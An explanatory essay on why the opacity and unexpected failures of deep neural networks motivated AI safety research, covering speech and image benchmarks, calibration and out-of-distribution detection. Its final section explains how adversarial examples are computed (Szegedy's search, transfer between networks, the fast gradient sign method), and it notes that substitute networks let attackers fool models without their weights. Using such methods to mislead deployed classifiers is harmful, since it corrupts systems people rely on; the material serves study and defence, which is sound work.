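# Opacity and unpredictable behaviour of deep neural networks as a reason for safety research

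## How deep networks came to speech and vision, and what was opaque about them

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple numerical units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, uses examples to set the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. By 2016, deep networks had overtaken older methods at transcribing speech and naming the objects in photographs. The people who built them could read every number in a network but still could not say why it gave the answers it did, a problem researchers call opacity. The networks also sometimes failed in ways that no one had expected from their test scores or from inspecting them. Several of the builders later gave this opacity and these unexpected failures as their reason for working on the safety of artificial intelligence.

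### From pixels to a confidence score

Take the task of recognising a handwritten digit. The standard collection for it is MNIST, a set of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. Each image has 784 pixels, so to a program it is a list of 784 brightness values. A unit in the first layer multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, write the sum for unit $j$ as

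$$x_j = b_j + \sum_i y_i w_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is the output of unit $i$ in the layer below (in the first layer, the brightness of pixel $i$), $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection and $b_j$ is the bias. The unit then passes this sum through a fixed curve. A common choice is $\max(0, x)$, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The bend in the curve matters: without it, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum and the extra layers would add nothing. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

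The last layer has one unit for each possible answer, ten in the case of digits. Their sums can be any numbers at all, and a function with the name softmax turns them into shares of 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes produces a sum of 4 for leopard, 2 for house cat and 1 for fence. The exponentials of these sums are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 64.7, gives shares of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The program's answer is "leopard", with a confidence score of 0.844.

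That score is not necessarily the chance that the answer is right. Softmax depends only on the differences between the sums, so lowering all three by eight, to −4, −6 and −7, leaves the shares unchanged. An image that produces low sums for every class can therefore get as high a score as a clear photograph of a leopard. The shares must also add up to 1, so the program cannot output "none of these" unless its builders have included a class for it.

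### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are worthless. The builders supply images labelled with the right answers. For each image the program computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for a single right answer is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the right class. The loss for the image above is 0.17 if it shows a leopard and 2.17 if it shows a house cat.

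An algorithm called backpropagation then applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the output back to the input, to find for every weight how fast the cost would change if that weight alone changed. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. At the output, the slope of the cost for each sum is the share minus its target (1 for the right class, 0 for the others). For the house cat that the network classified as a leopard, the slopes are 0.844 for leopard, −0.886 for house cat and 0.042 for fence. The step therefore lowers the leopard sum, raises the cat sum and slightly lowers the fence sum. The program repeats this for many thousands of small random batches of images.

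No step in this procedure concerns the reasons for an answer. Any setting of the weights that lowers the cost will do.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gives figures for some small MNIST networks that show how adding layers improves accuracy but makes the weights harder to interpret. One classifier connected the pixels directly to the softmax. Each of its 7,840 weights tied one pixel to one digit, so anyone could print them as ten pictures and look at them. It got 7.4% of the test images wrong. Another classifier had two layers of 100 units in between, for a total of 89,400 weights, and got 1.64% wrong. Its weights could not be printed as one picture per digit, because a weight in the middle of the network connects one unnamed quantity to another.

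### The results of 2012

ImageNet, the collection that changed computer vision, contained over 15 million photographs from the web, which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had sorted into roughly 22,000 categories. From 2010, a yearly competition used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (checks during development) and 150,000 for the final test. By custom, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the program's five highest-scoring ones.

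Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 650,000 units, and 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning that each unit takes in a small patch of the layer's input and the same weights are used for every patch. Training ran through the 1.2 million images about ninety times in batches of 128, adjusting the weights about 840,000 times in all. This took five or six days on two graphics cards.

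Their entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning figure slightly overstates how well the method worked, because it averages the outputs of seven networks, two of which had also trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still eight points below the runner-up's. By 2015, better hardware and deeper networks had cut the error rate by a further factor of three.

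Speech recognition was also moving to deep networks. Recognisers of the time combined an acoustic model, which estimated the speech sound in each short slice of a recording, with a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Hinton, Deng and their colleagues at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported results from replacing the old acoustic model with a deep network. On Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations, the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of training speech. An older-style system needed about 2,000 hours and several passes over each recording to reach 18.6%.

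Three years later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu removed most of the remaining hand-built parts in *Deep Speech 2* (2015). Their network took in a spectrogram, a record of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and output a probability for each letter of the alphabet. They trained the English version on 11,940 hours of speech.

### What people could read in the older systems

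The systems that lost these contests used features that engineers had designed by hand. In vision, a feature might be a histogram of the colours in a picture, or a rough measure of how brightness changes from point to point. Szegedy and colleagues note that a single such feature is often easy to interpret by linking it to something in the image. In speech, engineers reduced each slice of sound to a short list of coefficients, chosen to discard whatever they thought irrelevant to telling sounds apart. When such a system confused two things, the obvious place to start looking was the feature that was supposed to separate them.

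The older systems were only partly transparent. The older Switchboard system described each of 9,304 sound states with a mixture of 40 bell curves in 39 dimensions, which required over 14 million averages for those curves alone, and nobody read them. People could read the list of features and see how the system was divided into parts, each with a job that somebody had chosen for it. In deep networks, the features themselves came out of training, and some vision researchers objected to this from the start. The Toronto group recalls, in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

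Some layers of a deep network are easier to interpret than others. AlexNet's first layer has 96 small filters. When the Toronto group displayed them as images, most were clearly stripes at various angles or blobs of colour. But these filters contain only about 35,000 of the network's 60 million weights.

To interpret units in the higher layers, researchers commonly looked for what the images that activated a unit most strongly had in common. Szegedy and his co-authors did this on MNIST and found, for instance, a unit that responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom. They then tried random mixtures of units and found that the images again shared a nameable trait. The same thing happened on AlexNet. They judged these similarities by eye and did not measure them. Still, if an arbitrary mixture can be described as neatly as a single unit, any claim to know what a given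 unit is "for" is much weaker.

### Three meanings of opacity

People call a program opaque for different reasons, and the remedies differ too. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) sets out a distinction that Jenna Burrell had drawn earlier that year.

A program can be opaque because a company keeps its method secret to protect its intellectual property, and a law requiring disclosure would help. It can also be opaque because most people lack the technical training to follow it, even when they have the code. Education helps with this, as does an independent expert who can advise the people the program affects. Finally, some kinds of machine learning, above all deep networks, produce models that are hard for anyone to interpret. Lepri and his co-authors call this intrinsic opacity, and their main suggestion was to use a different model that is easier to interpret, though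 it might be less accurate.

The argument for safety research concerns only intrinsic opacity. The Toronto group had AlexNet's code, weights and training images, and few people knew more about such networks, so neither disclosure nor education would have helped them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to size, since a person competent to understand how such a system works may still be unable to examine all its units and weights. That seems right, and it means that opacity is not unique to neural networks. A decision tree, which is a list of nested if-then questions, is the standard example of a readable model, but nobody could read through one with a million branches.

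### Opaque is not the same as unpredictable

Discussions of the "black box problem" tend to conflate several complaints. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) lists opacity and unpredictability among them, as distinct but connected issues. It is important to keep the two separate when judging the evidence, because either can occur without the other.

COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, is a fairly simple statistical model. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) attributes the tool's opacity to trade secrecy alone, since a reviewer with statistical training could follow its reasoning if the company released it. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. So a model can be simple enough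 to understand and still go badly wrong, though COMPAS is an imperfect example because outsiders could not read it beforehand and might have spotted the problem if they had.

The MNIST classifier with no middle layers is a clearer example. All of its weights can be shown in ten pictures, yet Szegedy and his colleagues could make it misclassify every image with small, deliberate changes to the pixels, which people had not expected from inspecting the weights.

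AlexNet, by contrast, had a very predictable error rate, even though nobody could explain its answers. Its creators found that error rates on the validation and test images never differed by more than about 0.1 percentage points, so the network's score on one large set of ImageNet photographs was a very good guide to its score on another.

### What a test score promises

Builders divide their labelled examples into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which they keep back. They do this because a large network can fit its training examples too closely, picking up what Hinton and colleagues describe as spurious regularities that are accidents of the particular examples. AlexNet was at high risk of this because it had 60 million weights and only 1.2 million labels to learn from. A label out of 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels carried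 about 12 million bits in total, far too few to determine the weights. The Toronto group had to add shifted and mirrored copies of the images, among other measures, to limit the problem. The smaller MNIST network made no errors on its training images, and only its 1.64% error rate on the test set measures how well it generalises, that is, how well it does on examples it has not trained on.

The inference from test score to future performance rests on an assumption: that the training images, the test images and the images the program will meet in use all come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of inputs with the same frequencies. If they do, and if each test image is an independent draw, elementary statistics gives the likely size of the error in the score. For an error rate $p$ on $n$ images it is

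$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With $p = 0.153$ and $n = 150{,}000$, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points. People can rely on that figure without understanding the network, because the calculation doesn't depend on how a program produces its answers.

The confidence score also relies on new images resembling the training images. Cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the softmax shares equal the true frequencies of the labels for each kind of image, so training pushes the scores towards accurate probabilities, but only for images like those in the training set. In the slides for their competition result, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) treated the outputs as probabilities that they could average across networks without correction. That was reasonable within the competition, where every photograph came from the same collection, but for other images nothing guarantees that the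 score matches the chance of being right.

A test set from the same collection as the training data also cannot expose a flaw that runs through the whole collection. Suppose every photograph of some object, in both sets, came from one camera that leaves a faint tint. A network that recognises the object by the tint will do well on both sets because the tint is a real pattern in the data, even though the network's builders did not intend it to learn that pattern.

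Researchers call a difference between the training inputs and the inputs in use a distributional shift. A change in how often each kind of input occurs is enough to cause one, even if every kind of input is familiar. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in quiet rooms and 60% wrong in traffic. If 99% of the words in its test set come from quiet rooms, its measured error rate is 5.55%. If the same recogniser, with the same weights, is then used in a phone where half the words are spoken in traffic, its error rate is 32.5%.

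## Tests of speech and image recognisers on accents, noise and unfamiliar data

In 2015, Amodei and colleagues tested an older Baidu speech recogniser on news sentences that people had read aloud on buses and in cafés, streets and pedestrian areas. Its word error rate was 67.94%, compared with 6.30% when the same speakers read the same sentences in a quiet place. Nobody had designed the noisy recordings to mislead a machine.

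### Baidu's tests on accents and noise

To compute a word error rate, a program lines up the transcript with the words actually spoken, using as few edits as possible. With $S$ wrong, $D$ missing and $I$ extra words against $N$ words spoken, the rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen lights off at nine this evening" and the transcript reads "please turn kitchen lights of at nine this evening then". The transcript omits "the", replaces "off" with "of" and adds "then". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if the transcript contains enough extra words.

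The Baidu tests compared two speech recognisers, DS1 and the newer DS2. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described DS1 as a network that learned to cope with background noise, echo and differences between speakers directly from data, with no hand-designed parts for any of them. The paper also reported that DS1 handled noise better than widely used commercial systems. That may well have been true, but its error rate in the noise of buses and cafés was still 68%. DS1 had trained on a little over 7,000 hours of speech, while DS2 had trained on far more and had eleven layers instead of five. Baidu's researchers also mixed recorded noise into 40% of DS2's training utterances. They did not tune either system to any of the test conditions.

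For comparison, the researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to transcribe the same clips, which lasted about five seconds each. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the researchers kept the better transcript. The workers could listen as often as they liked and took 27 seconds on average. The accented recordings came from VoxForge, a public collection of clean read speech, with 1,024 clips for each group of accents. The noisy recordings came from CHiME, a public competition in recognising speech against background noise. The word error rates, in per cent, were as follows.

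| Test recordings | DS1 | DS2 | Human transcribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read news (Wall Street Journal, 1992 set) | 4.94 | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean set) | 7.89 | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| American and Canadian accents | 15.01 | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 28.46 | 13.56 | 8.15 |
| Accents from the rest of Europe | 31.20 | 17.55 | 12.76 |
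| Indian accents | 45.35 | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| CHiME, read in quiet | 6.30 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| CHiME, read in real noise | 67.94 | 21.79 | 11.84 |
| CHiME, noise added to quiet recordings | 80.27 | 45.05 | 31.33 |

On clean read speech, Deep Speech 2 was about as accurate as paid human transcribers, and often slightly more accurate. In real noise it made nearly twice as many errors as they did, a gap that its scores on clean speech gave little reason to expect.

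The CHiME comparison is the better controlled of the two because the speakers and sentences stay the same and only the surroundings change. Real noise multiplied the human error rate by 3.4, DS2's by 6.5 and DS1's by 10.8. DS2, the newer system, was more accurate than DS1 and lost less of its accuracy in noise.

On accented speech, DS2 made roughly half as many errors as DS1 in every group, including American and Canadian speakers. The absolute gap in error rate between that group and Indian speakers therefore shrank from 30 percentage points to 15, but the relative gap barely changed, because both systems made about three times as many errors for Indian speakers as for Americans and Canadians.

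VoxForge also has no equivalent of CHiME's quiet recordings. Different people recorded each accent, perhaps with worse microphones in some groups than in others, so accent may not explain all of the difference in error rates. The human scores are a partial check on this, because bad recordings are hard for people too. But the transcribers mostly lived in the United States, and their error rate rose from 4.85% on American and Canadian speech to 22.15% on Indian speech. The near-tie between DS2 and people on Indian accents is therefore weak evidence of human-level performance, since listeners in India would presumably have done much better.

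Error rates fell fairly regularly as training data grew. When the Baidu group trained one network design on random portions of its English recordings, going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut the error rate from 13.80% to 8.46% on ordinary speech and from 22.99% to 13.59% on noisy speech. At every size they tried, from 120 hours up, the noisy rate was between 1.6 and 1.8 times the ordinary one. A developer who already had a noisy test set could therefore forecast quite well how much another thousand hours would help, which is a reason not to call such failures simply unpredictable. The researchers suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to check.

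None of these results includes the network's confidence. Some builders of speech systems have remarked that errors in noise were often made with high confidence, but the Baidu tables cannot be used to check this.

### Image recognisers outside their own collections

Vision researchers had run into the same problem before deep networks became standard. In 2011 Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of twelve research collections a photograph came from. Most of the collections were meant to be varied samples of the visual world, so this should have been very hard. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and was still improving as they gave it more examples. When they used only cropped images of cars from five of the collections, it identified the source correctly 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101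 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

They then trained classifiers to find cars using one collection and tested them on others. They scored the results by average precision, which reaches 100% when a program ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. Across six collections, the average was 53.4% when training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they did not. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored 96.9% on that collection and 26.7% on the others. The one trained on PASCAL VOC, another standard collection, scored 35.2% on its own collection and 32.6% on the others, so its lower score on its own images better predicted how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

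Scores sometimes rose on unfamiliar data. Classifiers trained on ImageNet to recognise people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on other collections, apparently because two of those collections contained easy pictures. A change of data can make a task easier or harder, and an average over several collections can hide both effects.

Torralba and Efros listed several likely causes. Collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers tend to shoot an object from the same few angles, and labellers disagree about the boundaries between categories. They thought the most neglected cause was the choice of negative examples, which for a car classifier are pictures without cars. To test this, they kept each collection's own cars but drew the pictures without cars from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20% on three of the six, which suggests that the classifier mistook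 some objects absent from the home collection for cars.

All these classifiers applied an older learning method to features that engineers had designed by hand. Models that are neither deep nor opaque can therefore also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, so these numbers alone don't support an argument for safety research based on opacity. The classifiers also learned from only 500 pictures of each object, so the drop may be a different size for a network trained on over a million images.

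In April 2016, Dodge and Karam tested four deep networks trained on ImageNet, including a copy of AlexNet, for *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They degraded 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set with blur, random noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression, applying each separately and at increasing strength.

All four networks lost accuracy quickly under blur and noise. One of them classified a Persian cat as a toy poodle when the image was slightly blurred, and as a chow-chow when it had a little noise. Dodge and Karam judged that people could still easily recognise the images at a noise level where the networks' average accuracy was below 20%, but did not test this. Compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality was very low, and reducing the contrast also had little effect.

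In the photographs examined individually, the score for the correct class fell as image quality got worse. That doesn't necessarily mean the network became less sure of its answer. When the score for "Persian cat" fell, the scores for other classes rose by the same total amount, and the whole increase could have gone to one wrong class.

Dodge and Karam also found that, inside one network, blur barely changed the responses of the first layer but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer. This showed where the damage appeared but didn't explain why blur was so much worse than compression. They guessed that the networks relied on fine texture, which blur removes. Later research on texture, summarised in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), supports this guess.

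Tests like these measure how much accuracy changes, and in which direction, under each condition on the tester's list. Someone fitting a network to a cheap camera in 2016 would have learned from them to worry about focus and not about compression. But Dodge and Karam had to run the experiment to find this out, and they described the networks' resistance to compression as surprising. Neither the networks' scores on clean photographs nor their published weights had shown this. A builder would have needed another experiment for rain on the lens or a scene at dusk, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such conditions.

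### Whether confidence scores give warning

Builders who cannot list every condition in advance would benefit from a program whose confidence dropped on inputs it could not handle reliably. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether this happens. The paper came out in October 2016 and cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from that June, so it was a response to the agenda and not part of the evidence behind it.

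The networks' confidence scores were misleading when taken at face value. A network that misclassified 1.69% of MNIST digits had an average confidence of 86% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the average confidence in wrong answers was 80%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the digit network images of random noise, its average confidence was 91%, and for printed letters it was 92%.

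The scores were much better as a ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a measure called AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST and 93% on CIFAR-10. The digit network's average confidence on random noise was 91%, but most genuine digits scored higher still, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. Someone would need to know how that network usually scored to recognise a confidence of 91% as a warning sign.

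The ranking is harder to use than an AUROC of 97% suggests. Somebody has to choose a cut-off below which a person checks the answer, and because mistakes are rare, many of the flagged answers are correct. On MNIST, only about 48% of flagged answers were wrong, averaged over the possible cut-offs. The ranking also worked worst where the new inputs differed only slightly from the old. A program that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on blog posts, and its AUROC for telling the two kinds of text apart was 61%.

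Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network to recognise speech sounds, then added noise from airports, restaurants, trains and other places to the recordings, which more than doubled its errors. The network's confidence scores separated noisy from clean recordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 98% and 100%, so its errors in noise were not always confident. The method worked only when they left the "blank" symbol out of the calculation, because networks of this type output it at most moments with high confidence, which would have masked the difference. With another design, whose accuracy hardly suffered in noise, the average AUROC over noisy and Chinese recordings was 80%. It rose to 97% when they added a component trained on artificially distorted speech to recognise abnormal inputs.

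Others soon improved on the 2016 method. In one comparison, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the original method also accepted 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports reducing this to 4.3% by widening the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. Such gains did not carry over everywhere, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the simple 2016 score as a general-purpose baseline that was not easy to beat.

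Confidence scores can mislead on familiar images too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. To measure how far a network is from this, they sort its $n$ answers into bins by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they take the difference between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and they average these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

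$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.53%, mostly from overconfidence. A five-layer network with a 1998 design was less accurate but had a calibration error of 4.85%. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, but did not claim to have proved the cause. They suggest, plausibly, that once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, its cross-entropy on those images can keep falling only if its confidence moves closer to 1. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images rose.

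The remedy they recommended, temperature scaling, divides all the sums in the last layer by one number, $T$, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the leopard picture's sums of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence score drops from 0.844 to 0.629. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With $T$ fitted on held-back images, the 110-layer network's calibration error fell from 16.53% to 1.26%.

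The method assumes that the held-back images come from the same distribution as the images the network processes in use, and it may fail when they do not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse under distributional shift.

### Speech and image tests in 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers have become much better at accents. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a July test of voice systems, the ten best had error rates of 4.38% to 6.96% on native English and 6.58% to 12.96% on English spoken as a second language. They therefore make roughly one and a half to two times as many errors with second-language speakers as with native speakers. The recordings differ from Baidu's, so the comparison with DS2's factor of three is rough. Background music is close to a solved problem for the best systems,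 with error rates of 2.63% to 3.96%, but with background noise the rates are still 12.46% to 19.51%.

Noise causes more recognition errors when the speaker is farther from the microphone. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading English in an echo-free chamber and simulated how the recordings would sound in furnished rooms. They then tested 15 leading open recognisers on them. The mean error rate was 4.4% on the original close recordings, 10.1% in rooms with light noise, and 41.3% where the speech had at most about four times the energy of the noise. Most of the rooms were simulated, but in the one real office they measured, error rates were similar for the simulated and real versions (27.7% and 29.0%).

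The 4.4% error rate is also encouraging for accented speech, since 13 of the 15 speakers were not native speakers of English, although the researchers had first removed about a quarter of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and other defects. It was nearly useless as a guide to performance in noise. The 15 systems all had error rates between 3.8% and 5.4% on close speech, but in heavy noise the rates ranged from 28.4% to 57.0%, and compressed models that had matched the others on clean speech did worst. The smallest versions of Whisper, OpenAI's open recogniser, exceeded 100% because they filled stretches of noise with repeated phrases or invented sentences.

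A speech recogniser that scores well on a standard test can still do badly on a less studied accent. For *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Dahal and Dahal (2026) collected recordings from 57 speakers. The large version of Whisper had an error rate of 38.15% on these recordings, compared with the 3.00% its developers report on LibriSpeech's clean set. The error rate for the large version of Conformer, another open recogniser, rose from 2.20% to 38.30%. These are older models, and the speakers recorded themselves on their own devices, so accent alone may not account for the whole difference. Dahal and Dahal present the comparison as descriptive. However, half of the sessions were clean and most of the rest had only mild noise, so bad recordings are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

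Commercial products still have problems in untested conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven dictation systems in October and November 2026. Zoom's Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on speech in a quiet room. When the speaker whispered, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, a gap that arose mainly because Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. The exact figures are uncertain because one person recorded all the messages and only 16 were whispered. The pattern held in a separate collection of 107 speakers, where four systems, including Zoom's, left out between 7% and 31% of whispered words and six others left out under 2%.

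Some such failures come from the software around the recogniser. Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind a small program that discards audio it classes as silence, and the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. The fault was in that program, so even a full explanation of the recogniser's weights would not have revealed it.

Image models have improved even more. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that blurred and otherwise degraded pictures are common on the web, so the older corruption tests are often no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web-scale collections. Its benchmark uses new distortions to make the task difficult again. Current models did worse on it than on ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs from 2019, but models now did better on it than people did. Dodge and Karam's observation that networks failed on images that people found easy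 no longer holds as a general rule.

Newer vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that models with more weights are not always more resistant to corrupted images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of corruption in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated, so the model that scores best on ordinary images may not be the best choice for corrupted ones. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests 13 models under 19 kinds of corruption, measuring both their accuracy and whether the probabilities they assign to possible answers become less reliable as the image gets worse.

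## Experiments in which tiny changes to an image reversed the answer

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used a network's own weights to calculate the smallest change to an image that would make the network mislabel it. They found such a change for every image and every network they tried, and it was usually too small to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

### Searching for the smallest harmful change

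Vision researchers had assumed that a network that classified an image correctly would also classify very similar images correctly. Two pictures that nobody can tell apart show the same object, so a network that does well on the test set should give them the same label.

To check this, Szegedy and his co-authors took an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, picked a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

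$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the network's labelling rule, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

It is hard to find exactly the smallest change $r$ that makes a deep network give an image $x$ the wrong label $l$, so the researchers instead minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}(x+r, l)$. The loss is the one used in training, but computed for the wrong label. Backpropagation can calculate how fast the loss changes with each pixel as easily as with each weight, so the search adjusts the pixels and keeps the weights fixed. The constant $c$ sets how heavily the search penalises a large change, and the researchers tried different values until they found a small change that still produced the wrong label.

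On AlexNet they chose photographs at random and asked for the label "ostrich", and the network duly labelled the altered versions as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, by the measure

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}{n}}$$

which is roughly the typical change to one of the $n$ pixel values. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, so this is a change of less than two levels. The method also worked on a car detector built on top of a network with about a billion weights, which had learned from some ten million YouTube images.

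Deliberate changes of size 0.06 raised the error rate of three small MNIST networks to 100%, but random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The networks misread between 2.0% and 2.1% of unaltered test digits and between 2.2% and 2.6% of digits with the random noise. In another test, the noise had size 1, as large as the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

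A training penalty that kept weights very small made the classifier with no middle layers more resistant but much less accurate. The distortion needed to change its answer rose from 0.062 to 0.14, and its error rate on ordinary digits rose from 7.4% to 20%.

### Transfer to other networks

A natural guess was that each network had its own random flaws, caused by its starting weights and its particular training examples. If so, an image built to mislead one network should have no special effect on another.

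Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. Then they altered the test digits to mislead A and measured the error rates of B and C on the altered digits.

| Test digits | Network B (same data as A, different layers) | Network C (different data, same layers as A) |
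|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered to mislead A, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, the changes transferred weakly to C, raising its error rate by less than four percentage points. The enlarged changes are much better evidence of transfer, since random noise of that size still had almost no effect. Some other rates were well below the 43%, however. Enlarged changes built for B misled C 22% of the time, and those built for C misled A 27% of the time. All of these networks were small and read only digits, so it was still unclear how well the effect would carry over to photographs.

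An image altered to fool one network can also fool another, so someone who wants to mislead a network does not need its weights, because a substitute trained on similar data may be enough. This transfer is also evidence against the errors being random flaws, since two networks with different training examples and different starting weights would have no reason to share random flaws.

### The linear account

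A year later, two of the same researchers proposed a simple explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a single weighted sum of pixel values, $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image gives

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the weighted sum grows most when every value with a positive weight goes up by $\epsilon$ and every value with a negative weight goes down by $\epsilon$. Each of these changes increases the sum, so with $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, it grows by $\epsilon m n$.

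A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Goodfellow and his co-authors used $\epsilon = 0.007$ for one photograph, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. If the average weight is 0.01 (an illustrative figure), the sum grows by $0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528$, or about 10.5.

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the contributions cancel, and the sum typically changes by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 0.027. The deliberate change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective, a factor of 388 for this photograph and 28 for an MNIST digit.

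In the picture discussed earlier, the sums were 4 for leopard, 2 for house cat and 1 for fence. Adding 10.5 to the fence sum raises the confidence score for "fence" from 0.04 to 0.999, while adding 0.027 leaves it at 0.04.

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough, because designers favour units that behave almost linearly, which are easier to train. The curve $\max(0,x)$, for example, is perfectly straight on either side of its bend. If they were right, a crude method that treats the whole network as linear should work, and they tested one, the fast gradient sign method:

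$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $J$ is the training loss for weights $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. The method needs one pass of backpropagation, whereas the 2013 search needed many. In the best-known example, which a University of Washington lecture reproduces, a network classified a photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as "gibbon" with 99.3%.

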